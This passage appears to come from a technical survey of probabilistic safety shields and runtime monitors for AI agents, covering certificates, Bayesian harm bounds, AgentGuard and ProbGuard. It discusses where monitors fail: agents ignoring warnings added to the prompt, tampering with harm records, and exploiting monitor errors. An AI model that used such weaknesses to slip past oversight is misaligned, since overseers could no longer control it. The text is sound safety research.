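Baheri and Wei say the test can refute a set of facts but never certify it. It covers only calls that appear often enough in the logs, and it can't detect a dependence on events several calls earlier. Looking further back quickly leaves too little data. When they also included the previous action, no row on the grid had enough data to test. A new language model can also produce kinds of transcript that the old logs don't contain.

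If engineers add a fact to the state because of the test, they should compute the certificate from logs that the test didn't use. The proof doesn't cover using the same data to choose the states and compute the certificate.

The method can tolerate a small dependence on history. If the next-state probabilities differ by an L1 distance of at most η between transcripts with the same abstract state, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2, the same bound as for a slightly wrong model. For a task of ten calls, keeping this increase to 0.01 requires η to be at most 0.002. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08. Chance alone could produce an even larger difference, so the test is far from being able to confirm a tolerance as small as 0.002.

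The shield also needs correct facts, but a fact such as "this email contains personal data" comes from a detector that sometimes makes mistakes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper bounds on the probability of a rule violation that hold however the errors are correlated. For example, two detectors that each miss 1% of cases will both miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but up to 1% if they tend to fail on the same emails. A designer who doesn't know the correlation should plan for 1%.

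### What to recompute after an environment update

The certificate remains valid with a new language model only if the environment, interface, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same. Baheri and Wei leave online updates of the shield to future work, but the steps for handling common changes follow from their construction.

| Change | What engineers have to do |
|---|---|
| New language model, same tools and permissions | Nothing for the certificate |
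| A tool's results become more or less likely | Collect new logs for that tool, rebuild its uncertainty sets and rerun the recursion |
| A tool can produce a new result | Add the result to the list, then do the same |
| New tool or permission | Define the new actions and their possible results, collect logs and rerun the recursion |
| A new fact matters for safety | Redefine the states and compute a new certificate |
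| Longer task or lower risk limit | Rerun the recursion with the existing sets |

If the new bound is above the limit, the program also has to forbid more calls.

In the meantime, the shield can treat the changed tool as if it had no data on that tool. This is safe if the list of possible results is complete, but engineers may have to collect the missing data themselves in a copy of the system, as with other cautious shields. They also have to notice the change, which is difficult if another company runs the service.

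Engineers who recompute the certificate on a schedule, as Brorholt and colleagues do with their shield, should divide δ among the updates. If an update arrives during a task, the rest of the task's tool calls must stay within the remaining risk budget.

### Bounding harm with many world models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that an action causes harm, which can depend on the whole history, so the method doesn't need a short list of facts. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each theory as observations arrive.

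Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their current probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. They reject an action if any theory they keep predicts too much harm. Averaging the theories' predictions isn't safe, because the true theory may be in the minority. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would block nearly everything, since some theory predicts harm from almost any action.

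Let π be the prior probability of the true theory. If α < δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability predicted by the remaining theories is never below the true harm probability for any action.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with three equally likely theories, in which the probability of a fall on the shortcut is 0.02, 0.06 and 0.20. With δ = 0.05, α has to be just under 0.0167. After 15 trips without a fall, the average prediction is 0.039, which is below the limit of 0.05. But the most dangerous theory still has a probability of 0.03, which is above α, so the robot keeps it and the bound is 0.20. The bound drops to 0.06 after 20 safe trips and to 0.02 after about 100.

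This works only if the true theory is on the list from the start. To choose α, the designers also need a lower bound on that theory's initial probability. If the list contains a million equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00000005, so the robot would need much more evidence to rule out the dangerous ones.

A theory can also include a change in the environment, such as a floor that someone waxes after 1,000 trips. The bound then remains valid through the change without a new certificate. But each possible waxing time is a separate theory, and adding these theories lowers the initial probability of each.

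Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations, using the theory with the largest product of current probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

Both rules were tested on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and "exploded" if its reward was too high. With a very small α, the first rule rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories. The second rule was about as cautious as the first rule was with a small α.

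Even a check that used the true probabilities often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a combined risk of 93%. Baheri and Wei avoid this by limiting the risk for the whole task.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make the same predictions until the record is wrong, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the check very probably keeps both theories until that point. It can therefore reject the first attempt to tamper, provided tampering is harm under the true theory.

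The calculations are the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate each theory's probability and to search for cautious theories, but note that an agent might learn to exploit the networks' errors.

### Learning how the agent behaves

Other researchers learn a Markov model of the agent itself. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that records each tool call and updates an MDP from the observed frequencies while the agent works. The model checker Storm regularly recalculates quantities such as the probability of success and the expected number of steps. If a value crosses a set threshold, the monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

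The example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. The monitor might learn that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. It could then detect when the agent is stuck in a loop and stop it before it wastes more money.

These frequencies depend on the agent's behavior as well as its environment, so switching to a new language model can suddenly make them wrong. The monitor also uses the frequencies without a confidence set, as the first shield in the file-system test did. Koohestani presents a proof of concept in which developers define the states by hand and the model checker rechecks the whole model each time.

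*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Pro2Guard*, 2025) also reduces the agent's situation to yes-or-no facts. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment and doesn't update it during operation. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. The threshold was 0.9 in both monitored rows.

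| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Asking the agent to reconsider preserved most of its usefulness, but the unsafe rate of 14.1% was above the 10% one might expect from a threshold of 0.9. The warning only adds text to the prompt, and the agent can ignore it.

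In simulated driving, the monitor warned of every violation in advance, by up to 38.7 seconds at a threshold of 0.7. But at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came up to 15.8 seconds ahead.

Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. By their analysis, estimating the safety probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks and 185 to 1,016 for driving. With 30 runs, an event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing in the data, and the driving model would then give it a probability of zero.
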